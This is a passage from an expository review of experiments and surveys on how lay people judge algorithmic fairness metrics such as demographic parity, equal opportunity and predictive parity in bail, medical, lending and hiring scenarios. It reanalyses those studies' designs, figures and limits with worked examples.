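The sampling intervals for the main results are about 71% to 87% for crime and 64% to 81% for cancer. The researchers had registered different predictions in advance, expecting most people's choices to match equal false negative or false positive rates for crime and equal accuracy for medicine. It is therefore very unlikely that they designed the experiment to favour demographic parity.

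The researchers also accepted only workers with a 99% approval rating, let each person take part once and required an explanation for every choice. They simulated participants who answered at random, and found that the software was unlikely to match them with demographic parity. In the crime scenario, the software matched between 72% and 82% of each subgroup with demographic parity, whether participants were grouped by gender, race, politics, education or age. Some subgroups were small, though, and 74% of the participants described themselves as liberal, compared with 33% of the US population.

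### What an 80% match leaves open

The 80% figure for crime is the share of participants whose choices fitted demographic parity much better than three other metrics. A participant who follows a different rule can still be matched with whichever of the four metrics most resembles it.

The original list did not include false positive parity (equal false positive rates), the subject of ProPublica's main complaint about COMPAS. A participant who cared about false positive parity could be matched only with another metric or with none.

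Demographic parity is also the only one of the four metrics that people can judge without looking at the true outcomes. They can count the positive predictions in each group and compare. To check false negative parity, they have to find the people who reoffended, count the mistakes among them by group, and turn the counts into rates. With ten people on the screen, a group may contain only one or two reoffenders.

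A participant who ignores the row of true outcomes and compares only predictions will look like a follower of demographic parity. Srivastava and colleagues give "It expected only black females to reoffend" as a typical explanation from this category. The writer may have believed that predictions should be equal regardless of who reoffends, or may not have checked who did. Another participant found the task harder than expected and asked, "is it discriminatory to predict correctly?" The simulation of random answers cannot distinguish a belief in equal predictions from a failure to check outcomes, because someone who always compares predictions answers consistently, unlike someone who guesses.

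The version that displays the disparities is a better test because it removes most of the mental arithmetic. For crime, 17 of 20 participants still matched demographic parity, so the arithmetic is unlikely to explain the whole result there. For cancer, only 9 of 20 did (45%, with an interval from 26% to 66%), although the paper describes the result in both scenarios as a majority. Perhaps people who see the disparities care more about errors in medicine, where an unequal share of positive diagnoses may just reflect who is ill.

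Srivastava and colleagues also regard the version without demographic parity as support for their conclusion. About half of the participants then had no match, as one would expect if many people were looking for a metric that was missing. But the other half matched one of the remaining metrics with a probability above 80%, which is a surprisingly large share if four in five people really judge by demographic parity. The displayed disparities may have changed how people judged, or people who judge by demographic parity may give answers that resemble another metric's once their own is off the list. The researchers changed the list and the display together, so their results can't separate these explanations.

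Another limit is that the two algorithms were equally accurate. This stopped participants from simply choosing the more accurate one, but they also never had to accept more errors in exchange for demographic parity, as the bank in the loan example would.

A separate survey by the same researchers did vary accuracy, offering three algorithms: one that was right for 89% of women and 99% of men, one for 90% and 92%, and one for 86% of both. Participants gave more weight to accuracy when errors could shorten a patient's life or send a defendant to prison than when the stakes were flu symptoms or bail. The equal option was worse for both women and men than the most accurate one, so someone who cared a great deal about equality could still reject it.

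Later work has repeated the conclusion without these conditions. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), for instance, uses demographic parity as its fairness measure and states that it captures lay people's perception of fairness better than competing metrics. The original experiment found only that when people compared equally accurate algorithms on ten pictured cases, their choices usually fitted demographic parity better than three other metrics.

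### Choices with a built-in trade-off

In *An Empirical Study on the Perceived Fairness of Realistic, Imperfect Machine Learning*, Harrison, Hanson and colleagues (2020) asked 502 Mechanical Turk workers to imagine a city choosing a model for bail decisions. Each person saw one pair of models. One model was equal across Black and white defendants on one property and unequal on another, and the other model was the reverse, so participants had to give up equality on one property to get it on the other.

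The four properties made six possible pairs. For each pair, the researchers varied which racial group had the worse rates, giving twelve conditions with about 40 people in each. They based some of the rates on COMPAS and invented the rest.

| Property | Unequal version | Equal version |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 79% and 53% (invented) | 61% (COMPAS) |
| Probability of bail | 65% and 41% (COMPAS) | 53% (invented) |
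| Defendants mistakenly denied bail (false positives) | 45% and 24% (COMPAS) | 35% (invented) |
| Race as an input | Used | Not used |

Participants saw the percentages in bar charts, so they didn't have to count anything. They rated each model separately, then said which one they would choose, with "unsure" as an option.

The clearest preference was for equal false positive rates over equal accuracy. When white defendants had the worse rates, 22 of 41 participants (53.7%) preferred the model with equal false positive rates and 6 (14.6%) preferred the one with equal accuracy. When Black defendants had the worse rates, the figures were 25 of 44 (56.8%) and 8 of 44 (18.2%). Across both conditions, 55% of all participants chose equal false positive rates, as did 77% of those who expressed a preference. Srivastava and colleagues gave participants no way to say they were unsure, so the two studies'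 percentages are hard to compare directly.

Some participants may also have chosen the model with equal false positive rates because it made fewer mistakes overall. With the invented numbers, if the two racial groups were the same size, it would classify 66% of defendants correctly, compared with 61% for the other model.

Another problem is that the survey described the false positive figure as the percentage of defendants mistakenly denied bail. If participants took that literally, the model wrongly denied bail to 35% of a group while making errors on only 21% of it, which is impossible. Both figures can be right if the 35% refers only to defendants who would have appeared for trial, but then at least 40% of the whole group would have to miss their trials.

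Harrison and colleagues found a statistically significant preference in only three of the twelve conditions. In each of the other nine, at least 24.4% of participants preferred the less popular model. The smallest minority in any condition was 14.6%. They concluded that asking the public to settle such trade-offs is unlikely to produce a consensus, and that a decision by a bare majority would leave many people unhappy.

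Participants who chose a model also didn't necessarily approve of it. In eight of the twelve conditions, participants significantly preferred a human judge to either model, with majorities of 58.3% to 80.5%. Many thought a judge could consider each case individually. And 39% of participants rated at least one model as at most somewhat biased but also at most somewhat fair. Some did so because the model mistakenly denied bail to many people of both races, which a fairness metric that only compares groups doesn't measure.

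### Why the two studies diverge

The 2020 study by Harrison and colleagues directly contradicts the 2019 result in favor of demographic parity in only one condition. One of the trade-offs it tested compares demographic parity with equal false positive rates. Among the 38 people who saw this trade-off with worse rates for white defendants, 47.4% preferred equal false positive rates and 15.8% preferred equal chances of bail. When Black defendants had the worse rates, there was no significant preference.

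Harrison and colleagues suggest that the display explains much of the difference. Participants who look at ten pictured people can estimate demographic parity almost at a glance, but they have to count and divide to get the false positive rate. In a bar chart, both take the same effort. They also point out that the adaptive tests didn't necessarily contain a trade-off. One of the two algorithms could be more unequal on several metrics at once, so a participant could name it without having to choose between those metrics.

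The display can only be part of the explanation, since 17 of the 20 participants who saw the disparities in the crime scenario still matched demographic parity. But Srivastava and colleagues' list of metrics didn't include false positive parity, and the later version that added it left out demographic parity. Checking their result against the later study would require offering both metrics together.

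The two studies also asked different questions. Srivastava and colleagues asked which algorithm was more discriminatory, which may lead people to look for groups that an algorithm singles out. Harrison and colleagues asked which model people would choose, and described a false positive as a defendant who was mistakenly denied bail. That wording draws attention to a person who suffers an injustice, while "accuracy", the other side of the trade-off, sounds much more abstract. An experiment that varied the display, the question and the list of metrics one at a time could show how much each matters.

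### Rankings and a rival rule

In *Balancing Act*, Alkhathlan, Cachel and colleagues (2024) included the order of students' grades as an obvious rival to the fairness metrics they tested. They asked 480 people to rate the fairness of scholarship rankings on a scale from 1 to 6. Each ranking had eight students from two groups, with $8,000 for first place and $1,000 less for each place below. The groups were Black and white students in half the conditions, and "yellow" and "purple" students in the other half.

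Both metrics concern demographic parity in rankings and are 0 for a fair ranking and 1 for an unfair one. Attribute rank parity (ARP) compares how often each group's member ranks higher across all pairs of students from different groups. With four students in each group, there are 16 such pairs. If the groups alternate down the list, the group in first place ranks higher in 10 pairs and the other in 6, so ARP is (10 − 6)/16 = 0.25. If one group takes the top two and bottom two places, each group ranks higher in 8 pairs and ARP is 0.

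The other metric, normalized discounted cumulative KL-divergence (NDKL), measures how far groups are from their proportional shares of the first place, the first two places, the first three and so on, with more weight on the top of the list. It therefore penalizes a ranking in which one group holds both of the top places, even if ARP is 0.

Participants consistently preferred rankings that followed the grades. They did so even when the ranking placed all four students in one group above all four in the other, which gave both metrics their worst possible value of 1. In written comments, many participants complained when a student with lower grades received more money. Others accepted that a student's circumstances could matter, but wanted to know how those circumstances had affected the ranking.

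When one group had six students with the better grades and the other had two, participants favoured NDKL's rankings in 40 of 64 comparisons and ARP's in 22. Alkhathlan and colleagues attribute this mainly to NDKL's rankings being closer to grade order. One of the two rankings that represented NDKL in this condition matched grade order exactly. Without grades as an explicit alternative, readers could have mistaken the same ratings for support for NDKL as a principle of fairness.

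The task made grades prominent, since participants saw them in a table and the scenario described merit scholarships. These results don't show that people would accept a ranking by credit score or predicted risk, where they may doubt that the number measures merit.

### Learning weights instead of choosing a winner

People may care about several metrics at once and also about accuracy. Metric elicitation is a procedure that tries to learn how much weight someone gives to each. Hiranandani, Narasimhan and Koyejo (2020), in *Fair Performance Metric Elicitation*, assume that people compare models by a cost of the form

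cost = (1 − λ) × weighted error rates + λ × weighted gaps between groups.

The number λ describes the trade-off between errors and gaps, from 0 (only errors matter) to 1 (only the gaps matter). The person only says which of two models is better, and never states λ or the weights.

Suppose the only error considered is refusing good payers. Model X refuses 20% of them in each of two groups. Model Y refuses 15% overall, but its rates for the two groups differ by 10 percentage points. If λ is the weight a person gives to the gap and 1 − λ is the weight given to the overall error rate, the penalty is 20(1 − λ) for X and 15(1 − λ) + 10λ for Y. These are equal when λ is 1/3, so someone who prefers Y must have a λ below 1/3. If the same person prefers X once the gap in Y grows to 20 points, their λ must be above 1/5. More comparisons can narrow the range further.

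The full procedure also has to learn the separate weights for each kind of error and each kind of gap, which it does in three steps:

- It compares models that treat all groups identically. The gaps are zero, so the answers depend only on the error weights.
- It gives some groups the error rates of a trivial model, such as one that approves everybody. It is then clear in advance which group has the higher rate of each error, and the answers reveal the weights on the gaps.
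- It searches for λ by repeatedly narrowing the range, as in the example.

Hiranandani and colleagues proved that the method recovers the weights approximately even if answers are unreliable when two models score almost the same on the metric. In their tests with simulated evaluators, the estimates were close to the true weights. At the precision they used, even the simplest case, with two outcomes and two groups, takes several hundred comparisons. Simulated evaluators can easily answer that many, but Srivastava and colleagues limited people to 20 tests, partly because the tests were slow and repetitive.

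The formula also limits which metrics the method can discover, because it contains only gaps in error rates, such as those in equal opportunity and equalized odds. A gap in approval rates also depends on the groups' base rates, so the formula cannot represent demographic parity when base rates differ. If someone judges by demographic parity, the procedure would still produce weights, but the weights would describe the wrong metric. Hiranandani and colleagues acknowledge that the assumed form may not match what people want, and they leave open whose preferences a developer should elicit.

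Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) ran the first test with people in *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice*, using a simpler version without a fairness term. Ten highly educated volunteers compared models for diagnosing cancer, and the software estimated how they weighed missed cancers against false alarms. The weights implied that a missed cancer was between about 2 and 31 times as bad as a false alarm. When the researchers asked directly for such a ratio, no volunteer could give one with full confidence.

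Each volunteer then made 15 more choices, and their estimated metric predicted between 73% and 100% of them, averaging 91%. Ali and colleagues note that they had no baseline for comparison. All ten volunteers considered missed cancers worse, so a single metric that weighs them heavily might have predicted most of the choices too. Testing whether each person's own metric predicts their choices better than somebody else's does could check this.

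Yokota and Nakao (2025), in *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Evaluation of ML Models*, applied individual weights to fairness, using a design similar to that of the 2019 experiment. In December 2022, 837 Mechanical Turk workers each made 20 choices between two models that predicted which of ten job applicants employers would hire. Participants saw each applicant's race, level of expertise and actual result. The researchers estimated seven weights per person, four for performance measures and three for fairness measures, rather than matching each person with one metric. They then divided the participants into five clusters with different priorities.

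Unlike the 2019 experiment, this allows someone to care about both accuracy and equal opportunity. It also describes several groups of people instead of picking a single winning metric. However, seven weights are a lot to estimate from 20 choices, particularly because some of the metrics overlap. Clustering methods also usually find clusters even when people guess, so it would help to know whether people land in the same cluster when they repeat the task.

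In each pair, the two models disagreed about only two of the ten applicants, and both were right about the other eight. In about half of the pairs, one model would by chance be right about all ten applicants and the other wrong about two. Choosing the perfect model in such a pair is little evidence of how someone would weigh accuracy against fairness. Yokota and Nakao also define counterfactual fairness as the share of all applicants who have high expertise and whom the model recommends. Unlike the usual test, this measure doesn't involve changing an applicant's race, so a high weight on it may just mean that participants wanted qualified people to get jobs.

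### Using disagreement with single decisions

Telukunta and Nadendla (2023), in *Towards Inclusive Fairness Evaluation via Eliciting Disagreement Feedback from Non-Expert Stakeholders*, ask even less of a critic, who sees one decision at a time and says only whether they agree with it. The method is intended for people such as kidney patients, who may have opinions about how a hospital allocates organs but cannot assess the medical data.

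The critic's answers take the place of the true outcomes. Suppose a system rates 100 people in one group as low, medium or high risk. It rates 40 of them low, and the critic agrees with 30 of these ratings, so 75% of the low ratings are right by the critic's standards. Comparing this percentage with another group's tests for predictive parity, and comparing the two groups' overall agreement rates tests for equal accuracy.

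Equal opportunity is harder to calculate because its denominator is everyone the critic would rate low. Suppose the critic disagrees with 20 of the 60 medium and high ratings. The critic might have rated all 20 of those people low, or none of them. Among people the critic would rate low, the share the system also rates low is therefore between 30/50 and 30/30, or 60% and 100%. Telukunta and Nadendla use a looser bound, which allows for the critic rating all 60 people low and gives a minimum of 30/90, or 33%.

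They tested their estimates on existing data from 400 crowd workers who had predicted whether defendants in the COMPAS records would reoffend. The average error was about 12 percentage points for equal opportunity and 17 for the gap in false positive rates. Errors this large could easily hide a gap that a bank or court would consider important.

The data weren't ideal for the purpose. The workers had made their own predictions, but Telukunta and Nadendla assumed they had seen COMPAS's ratings and counted any difference from those ratings as disagreement. The predictions were also yes or no, so disagreeing with one answer means choosing the other, and equal opportunity can be calculated exactly rather than bounded. Some results fell outside the bounds, which the researchers attribute to people not following the rules of probability. A mismatch in the data or the calculation is a more likely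 cause, because the bounds follow from counting and hold whoever supplies the answers.

The method estimates the size of a gap, assuming the critic's judgements are correct. It doesn't show which metric the critic prefers, and someone else still has to decide which gap matters. A critic who is biased against one group will make a model with the same bias look fair.

### Features outside the metrics

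In all of these experiments, people can express a preference only about what the researchers include. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, included much more than error rates. They asked 1,919 US job seekers to make eight choices each between hiring systems that varied in six features. This was a conjoint experiment, which sets each feature at random so that researchers can estimate how much it changes the chance that people choose a system.

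| Change to the system | Average change in the chance of being chosen (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| A human decides after AI suggestions, instead of AI alone | +28.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% of qualified applicants | +28.5 |
| Rejected applicants can ask for human review | +15.6 |
| Applicants can request a human evaluation from the start | +12.9 |
| The system gives a meaningful explanation | +12.8 |
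| An independent bias audit is available | +6.8 |

Harrison and colleagues also found a preference for human judges, which fits with the importance of human involvement here. The low figure for the bias audit is harder to interpret because participants learned only whether an audit was available, not its results or how the system treated different groups. They might have reacted much more strongly if told that a system rejected twice as many qualified women as men.

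These are average effects, and Wang and colleagues warn that they are not the preferences of a majority. Suppose a feature makes 60 people 5 percentage points more likely to choose a system and 40 people 20 points less likely. The average effect is −5 points, although most people like the feature.

The same method would be hard to apply to fairness metrics, because the metrics constrain one another when base rates are fixed. An experiment that chose the value of each metric at random would mostly show people models that could not exist.

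People may not have one preferred metric for these experiments to infer. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) asked 85 people to rate three models for detecting cancer in two racial groups. Two of the models were equally accurate for both groups, and the third was more accurate for one. Participants favoured equal accuracy when they had no information about how well separate models worked for each group, or when those models worked equally well. When one group's separate model was better, they tended to rate the model that preserved the difference as fairer. The same people therefore appeared to support equal accuracy in some questions and reject it in others.

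## Experiments that change what evaluators know about the same results

People who see the same results may disagree because they have different beliefs about what caused the results or different ideas of what fairness requires. Researchers can begin to tell these reasons apart by keeping the results the same and varying the information or guidance that participants get. In their cancer experiment, Tong and colleagues varied two pieces of information.

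### When people accept unequal accuracy

Its 28 questions combined seven descriptions of how well a separate model worked for each race with four descriptions of the training data. In one question, a model trained only on Race A's data was right 88% of the time, a model trained only on Race B's data was right 78% of the time, and there was three times as much data for Race A. Participants then rated three models for use with both races, from 1 (most unfair) to 7 (most fair):

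| Joint model | Accuracy for Race A | Accuracy for Race B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal, at the higher level | 88% | 88% |
| Equal, at the average | 83% | 83% |
| Unequal | 88% | 78% |

Participants preferred equal accuracy unless they knew that the separate models differed. With no information about those models, they rated the equal model with the higher accuracy as the fairest. When the separate models differed by 10 percentage points, the unequal model had the highest average rating. Its rating was significantly higher than that of the equal model with average accuracy. The difference between it and the more accurate equal model was less certain (p < 0.1 in three of four versions).

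Even a tie with the more accurate equal model would be surprising, because that model would avoid 10 wrong results per 100 patients of Race B without reducing accuracy for Race A. Participants may have doubted that such a model was possible, since a model built for Race B was only 78% accurate. Tong and colleagues suggest that people used the separate models as a reference point. If asked which model a hospital should use, the same people might have picked the more accurate one.

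The amount of data also seemed to affect ratings. When Race A had more data and higher accuracy, scarce data could explain Race B's lower accuracy, and the three models' ratings didn't differ significantly. When Race A had more data but lower accuracy, scarcity couldn't explain the gap, and participants rated the unequal model significantly higher in three of four comparisons. People may be more willing to accept a gap that comes from harder cases than one a hospital could reduce by collecting more data. However, Tong and colleagues compared the models only within each condition, so they didn't test whether the preference was stronger in one condition than in the other. They also report average ratings, which can't show whether the extra information made participants agree with each other more.

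The sample was largely technical. Tong and colleagues recruited through a university's electrical engineering and computer science department, graduate dormitories and LinkedIn groups on data science, and 52 of the 85 participants rated their knowledge of machine learning above the midpoint of the scale. Such people know that a model trained on little data tends to be weak, but a patient might not make that connection. The researchers kept only 85 of the 194 people who finished the survey, excluding anyone who rushed, gave nearly the same rating throughout or answered repeated questions very differently. These checks remove careless answers but can also remove people with no settled opinion.

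### Infra-marginality

Tong and colleagues designed their experiment around infra-marginality, a problem in tests for discrimination. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) explains that two groups of borrowers can repay at different rates even without discrimination, because their distributions of risk differ.

Suppose a bank knows every applicant's chance of repaying and lends to everyone whose chance is at least 50%. As in the earlier loan example, 60 of 100 applicants in Group A and 30 of 100 in Group B would repay, on average:

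| Chance of repaying | Group A applicants | Group B applicants | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60 | 10 | Approve |
| 60% | 10 | 10 | Approve |
| 20% | 30 | 80 | Refuse |

The bank applies one standard to everybody, but most of the metrics differ:

| Metric | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 70% | 20% |
| True positive rate | 54/60 = 90% | 14/30 = 47% |
| False positive rate | 16/40 = 40% | 6/70 = 9% |
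| Predictive value of an approval | 54/70 = 77% | 14/20 = 70% |
| Accuracy | 78% | 78% |

How the bank treats marginal applicants, those close to the 50% cut-off, shows how strict it is. The metrics average over everyone on one side of the cut-off, including people far from it. Most of Group A's borrowers have an 80% chance of repaying, but only half of Group B's do, so Group A's borrowers repay more often.

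An investigator who looked only at repayment could conclude that the bank was stricter with Group A. Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, give a similar example, in which the same 50% cut-off for both groups leads to repayment rates of 71% and 64%. They propose checking approval rates too. If a group gets fewer loans and also repays more often, it must have faced a higher cut-off, provided that the group's share of applicants rises or falls steadily with the chance of repaying. In the bank example, Group A repays more often but also gets more loans, so the combined test finds no evidence of discrimination against it.

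In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) argue that a single cut-off on risk is often a better starting point than equal error rates. Their argument depends on risk estimates being accurate and on errors being about equally harmful for everyone. COMPAS scores in Broward County fail the first condition when men and women are scored on the same scale. Women with a score of seven reoffended less than 50% of the time, while men with the same score reoffended more than 60% of the time, so a single cut-off on the score would be stricter with women.

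Data can show whether a score means the same risk for both groups, but not whether one cut-off is fair if it gives 70 loans to Group A and 20 to Group B.

Tong and colleagues showed participants the accuracy of separate models instead of base rates or risk distributions, because they thought people without technical training might misread base rates. But accuracy is an imperfect substitute. In the loan example, accuracy is 78% for both groups, although their risks are very different. Lower accuracy for Race B could also come from poor scans or missing records, which few people would call a legitimate difference.

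### Guidance about benefit and desert

In *Utility on the brain*, Kandul, Hertweck and Leicht-Deobald (2026) gave all participants the same facts and varied only the guidance. At a laboratory in Zurich, 109 STEM students imagined an employment agency that coaches the job seekers it expects will find work afterwards. In the scenario, nobody could find a job without coaching. The students saw tables of correct and incorrect predictions for white and Black job seekers, rated the fairness of the allocation, and then chose one of four measures for comparing the groups.

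For 54 participants, the choice was a plain list of four measures. The other 55 reached a measure by answering two questions:

- Who benefits? Participants could choose everyone who gets coaching, only those who get coaching and find a job, or everyone whom the agency classifies correctly.
- Who deserves the benefit? Participants could compare the average benefit of all job seekers, or only of those who would find a job, on the grounds that coaching the others wastes money.

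| Measure | White and Black job seekers | Unguided choices | Guided choices | Guided choices if made at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 77% and 72% | 19 (35%) | 6 (11%) | 17% |
| Share who get coaching (demographic parity) | 88% and 67% | 14 (26%) | 8 (15%) | 17% |
| Share who get coaching among those who would find work (equal opportunity) | 78% and 69% | 17 (31%) | 31 (56%) | 50% |
| Share of all job seekers who get coaching and find work | 69% and 46% | 4 (7%) | 10 (18%) | 17% |

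The two sets of choices clearly differ (a chi-squared test on these counts gives p ≈ 0.002), but the guidance may not have changed anyone's idea of fairness. Anyone who counted only the people who would find work was led to equal opportunity, whatever they thought about benefits. Three of the six combinations of answers therefore led to that measure, and one led to each of the others. Kandul and colleagues found no significant difference between the guided choices and random ones (p = 0.64). The participants may have been guessing, or they may have held firm views that happened to split in proportions similar to those of random choices.

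Guidance raised agreement only slightly more than the change in format would have if everyone had chosen at random. Two randomly chosen participants picked the same measure 28% of the time without guidance and 37% of the time with it, while random choice would have given 25% and 33%. Guided participants also saw only two of the four measures at the final step. Showing them all four afterwards could have tested whether the guidance had changed their minds.

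Kandul and colleagues emphasise the increase in support for the last measure, which best fits their view of benefit. They report a z-score of 3.28 for the increase, but support rose from 4 of 54 people to 10 of 55, which gives a z-score of about 1.7 and isn't significant at the usual 5% level.

Some of the percentages must also be mislabeled. If 88% of white job seekers got coaching and 69% got coaching and found work, then coaching failed for 19%. But if that 69% made up 78% of the people who would find work, then about 88% of the group would find work, so coaching could fail for at most 12%. Either the 88% and 67% are base rates, or the 78% and 69% are predictive values. The gaps between the groups are similar under both corrections, and participants worked from tables of counts, so the mistake probably didn't affect their choices.

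Participants rated the allocation again after calculating their chosen measure for both groups. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average ratings were 3.4 for overall fairness, 3.2 for fairness to Black job seekers and 5.3 for fairness to white job seekers. The ratings of guided and unguided participants did not differ significantly (p = 0.313), and the guidance accounted for about 0.6% of the variation.

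The ratings did differ by measure. People who had chosen accuracy (a gap of 5 points) rated the allocation's overall fairness 4.2 on average. The average was 3.4 among those who chose equal opportunity (9 points), 3.0 for demographic parity (21 points) and 2.5 for the last measure (23 points). Kandul and colleagues conclude that the size of the gap affects perceived fairness, while the choice of measure does not. But each measure always came with the same gap, so the experiment could not separate their effects. Participants had also rated the allocation before choosing a measure, and those who already thought it fairly reasonable may have preferred accuracy.

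If these averages apply to guided and unguided participants alike, the change in choices would lower the overall rating by only about 0.2 points. With 109 people, the experiment would usually fail to detect a difference smaller than about half a point. It shows no large effect of guidance on the ratings, but it can't rule out a small one.

About 65% of the unguided participants expected their own choice to be the most popular, although the most popular measure received only 35% of the votes. People may not notice that others use a different standard until someone asks them to name it.

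### When information changes little

*Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2025) varied whether participants were told about past injustice. Its 1,193 US participants read about an algorithm used for hiring or bail. The algorithm favoured people from historically marginalized groups, favoured people from privileged groups, or treated equally qualified people (or defendants with similar records) alike. A fourth version didn't specify how the algorithm treated these groups. Some participants first read two paragraphs about past and present discrimination by employers or courts.

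The paragraphs had no significant effect on how people rated any of the algorithms. Almost everybody preferred equal treatment to favouring the privileged, but people disagreed about favouring the marginalized. In the hiring experiment, liberals rated favouring the marginalized about as highly as equal treatment, while conservatives rated it about as poorly as favouring the privileged. In the bail experiment, non-white and white participants were divided in a similar way.

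Lima and colleagues attribute the disagreement partly to different beliefs about which groups are marginalized, since liberals named more of them, which would make the disagreement partly factual. But 82% of participants named racial minorities, and participants on average still rated the algorithm that favoured marginalized groups lower than the one that treated people equally. Many people probably accept that a group has suffered discrimination without thinking that an algorithm should favour it.

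The paragraphs also gave sceptics only weak evidence, because they named no groups. In the hiring experiment, Lima and colleagues recruited the people who read the paragraphs a week later than they recruited the other participants, so the bail experiment is the cleaner test.

Information about how an algorithm works has mixed effects too. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, a review by Starke, Baleis and colleagues (2021), describes one study in which transparency raised perceived fairness and another in which it had no significant effect. Participants' comments in *Explaining Models* (Dodge, Liao and colleagues, 2019) suggest one reason. Some participants gave low ratings because they didn't understand how the system used the data, and a better explanation might change those ratings. Others rated every case similarly because they generally trusted or distrusted machine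 learning.

### Different beliefs about the inputs

The strongest evidence that factual beliefs drive disagreement comes from a survey about the information an algorithm uses. In *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues (2018) asked 576 people in the US to rate how fair it was to use each of ten kinds of information from the COMPAS questionnaire for bail decisions. Participants also rated each kind of information on eight properties, including its relevance, its reliability, whether a person can choose it, and whether it can cause someone to breach bail.

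Of the 196 Mechanical Turk participants, 95% thought it fair to use the current charges and 94% thought it fair to use a defendant's own criminal history. They were almost evenly divided on personality, which 46% called fair and 44% unfair.

The researchers then trained a single statistical model for all participants, which used a person's ratings of an input's properties to predict whether that person would call the input fair. It was right 88% of the time for the Mechanical Turk sample and 87% for the other 380 people. Always predicting "fair" (which here includes neutral answers) would have been right 57% of the time in the Mechanical Turk sample. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues conclude that people reason in similar ways but start from different beliefs. Participants disagreed most about causes, such as whether belonging to a protected group can lead to a certain input, so better data might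 settle part of the dispute.

That conclusion depends on how factual the eight properties are. Relevance was by far the best predictor, and each extra point multiplied the odds of a "fair" verdict by about 2.5. But calling something "relevant for making this decision" is close to calling it fair to use. People may also adopt beliefs that suit a verdict they have already reached. Ratings of the properties were similar in a separate pilot survey that left out the fairness question, so asking about fairness probably didn't distort them. To find out whether the belief or the verdict came first, researchers would have to change people's beliefs and see whether their verdicts change too.

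The survey was also about inputs, so applying its conclusion to fairness metrics is an inference. Two people can agree that criminal history is a fair input and still disagree about whether false positive rates should be equal. The two properties closest to group metrics were whether using an input harms protected groups and whether group membership causes the input. Neither was significantly related to the verdicts once the model included the other properties.

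*Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness* (Grgić-Hlača, Weller and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey of 329 people about the fairness of using eight inputs for bail decisions. People across the political spectrum ranked the inputs in nearly the same order, but the most conservative participants rated them about one point fairer on a seven-point scale than the most liberal did. People can apparently agree about which inputs are fairer than others and still disagree about which are fair.

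### Disagreements of fact and of value

A disagreement is factual if evidence about the world could in principle resolve it. It is a disagreement of value if it would remain among people who shared all the relevant facts. Many arguments about a metric contain both:

| Factual question | Evidence that could answer it | Question of value that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Is a cancer model worse for Race B because of scarce data? | Collect more data for Race B and retrain the model | Should a hospital use the unequal model in the meantime? |
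| Does coaching help people who don't find a job? | Follow their later skills, health and income | Do people with poor job prospects deserve the same chance of a place? |
| Does a risk score mean the same for men and women? | Compare how often men and women with the same score reoffend | Should both groups face the same cut-off? |
| Do more loans now improve a group's repayment later? | Try a more generous rule and track repayment | How many extra defaults are acceptable in the meantime? |

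The last row matters because base rates aren't always fixed. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) models mathematically how people respond to the incentives an algorithm creates. For example, applicants who expect a refusal whatever they do have less reason to build a good credit record. In its model, a system can achieve both equal error rates and predictive parity, but only if the same classification carries different rewards or penalties for different groups. This removes the mathematical conflict but raises a question of value, since many people would object to unequal consequences for the same classification.

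Researchers could separate the two kinds of disagreement by asking about each possible explanation in turn. Suppose 100 people split evenly over whether an unequal cancer model is fair. When asked to assume that scarce data caused the gap, 90 call the model unfair. When asked to assume that Race B's cancers are harder to detect, 90 call it fair. Most of the original disagreement was about the cause, and evidence could settle it. If the group still split evenly under both assumptions, knowing the cause would not resolve the disagreement. The experiment by Tong and colleagues comes close to this design because every participant answered under all the conditions. An analysis of individual answers could show who changed their mind.

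Giving the model better information could also end some disputes. If the bank in the loan example knew exactly who would repay, it could approve only those applicants, 60 in Group A and 30 in Group B. The result would satisfy equal opportunity, equalized odds and predictive parity, so supporters of those three metrics would have no reason to disagree about it. But the approval rates would still be 60% and 30%, and a supporter of demographic parity could accept all the facts and still call the result unfair.

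## Surveys that ask people to pick a metric

People who accept all the facts and still call a result unfair can often say which rule they would prefer, so some researchers ask directly. They describe several metrics in everyday words, and participants rate each description, choose the one they like best, or both. For example, a survey might describe equal opportunity as hiring the same proportion of qualified men and qualified women.

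Researchers who use this design don't have to infer anyone's metric from choices between models, but they have to assume that participants understand the descriptions. Suppose 70% of people prefer equal opportunity and 30% prefer predictive parity, and a share m of each camp mixes up the two descriptions. Measured support for equal opportunity is then

0.7(1 − m) + 0.3m.

If a quarter of people are confused, measured support falls from 70% to 60%. If half are, it is 50% whatever the true shares are. Both confusion and guessing make opinion look more evenly split than it is.

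### How well people understand the descriptions

*Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics* (Saha, Schumann and colleagues, 2020) used quizzes to test how well people understand these metrics. In the first survey, 147 US adults read a short scenario and a rule based on demographic parity, for example that women's share of job offers should equal their share of the applicants. They then answered nine questions about what the rule allows. One was whether a manager who follows the rule can always make offers only to the most qualified applicants, which is false. The average score was 6.2 out of 9. Seven of the questions had only two possible answers, so someone guessing would get 3.5 of those right on average.

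Of the 146 participants who answered a question about whether they had applied the rule, 57 said they had used their own ideas of a correct decision, either alone or together with the rule. Those 57 scored an average of less than 5 out of 9, compared with 7.1 for participants who said they had used only the rule.

In the second survey, 349 people each saw one of four hiring rules, with pictures to illustrate it. Saha and colleagues expressed the scores as percentages, which averaged 53%, and compared the rules after allowing for education:

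| Rule | What has to be equal for men and women | Score compared with demographic parity |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Share of applicants who get offers | – |
| Equal false positive rates | Share of unqualified applicants who get offers | −5 points |
| Equalized odds | Both error rates | −8 points |
| Equal false negative rates (equal opportunity) | Share of qualified applicants who get no offer | −11 points |

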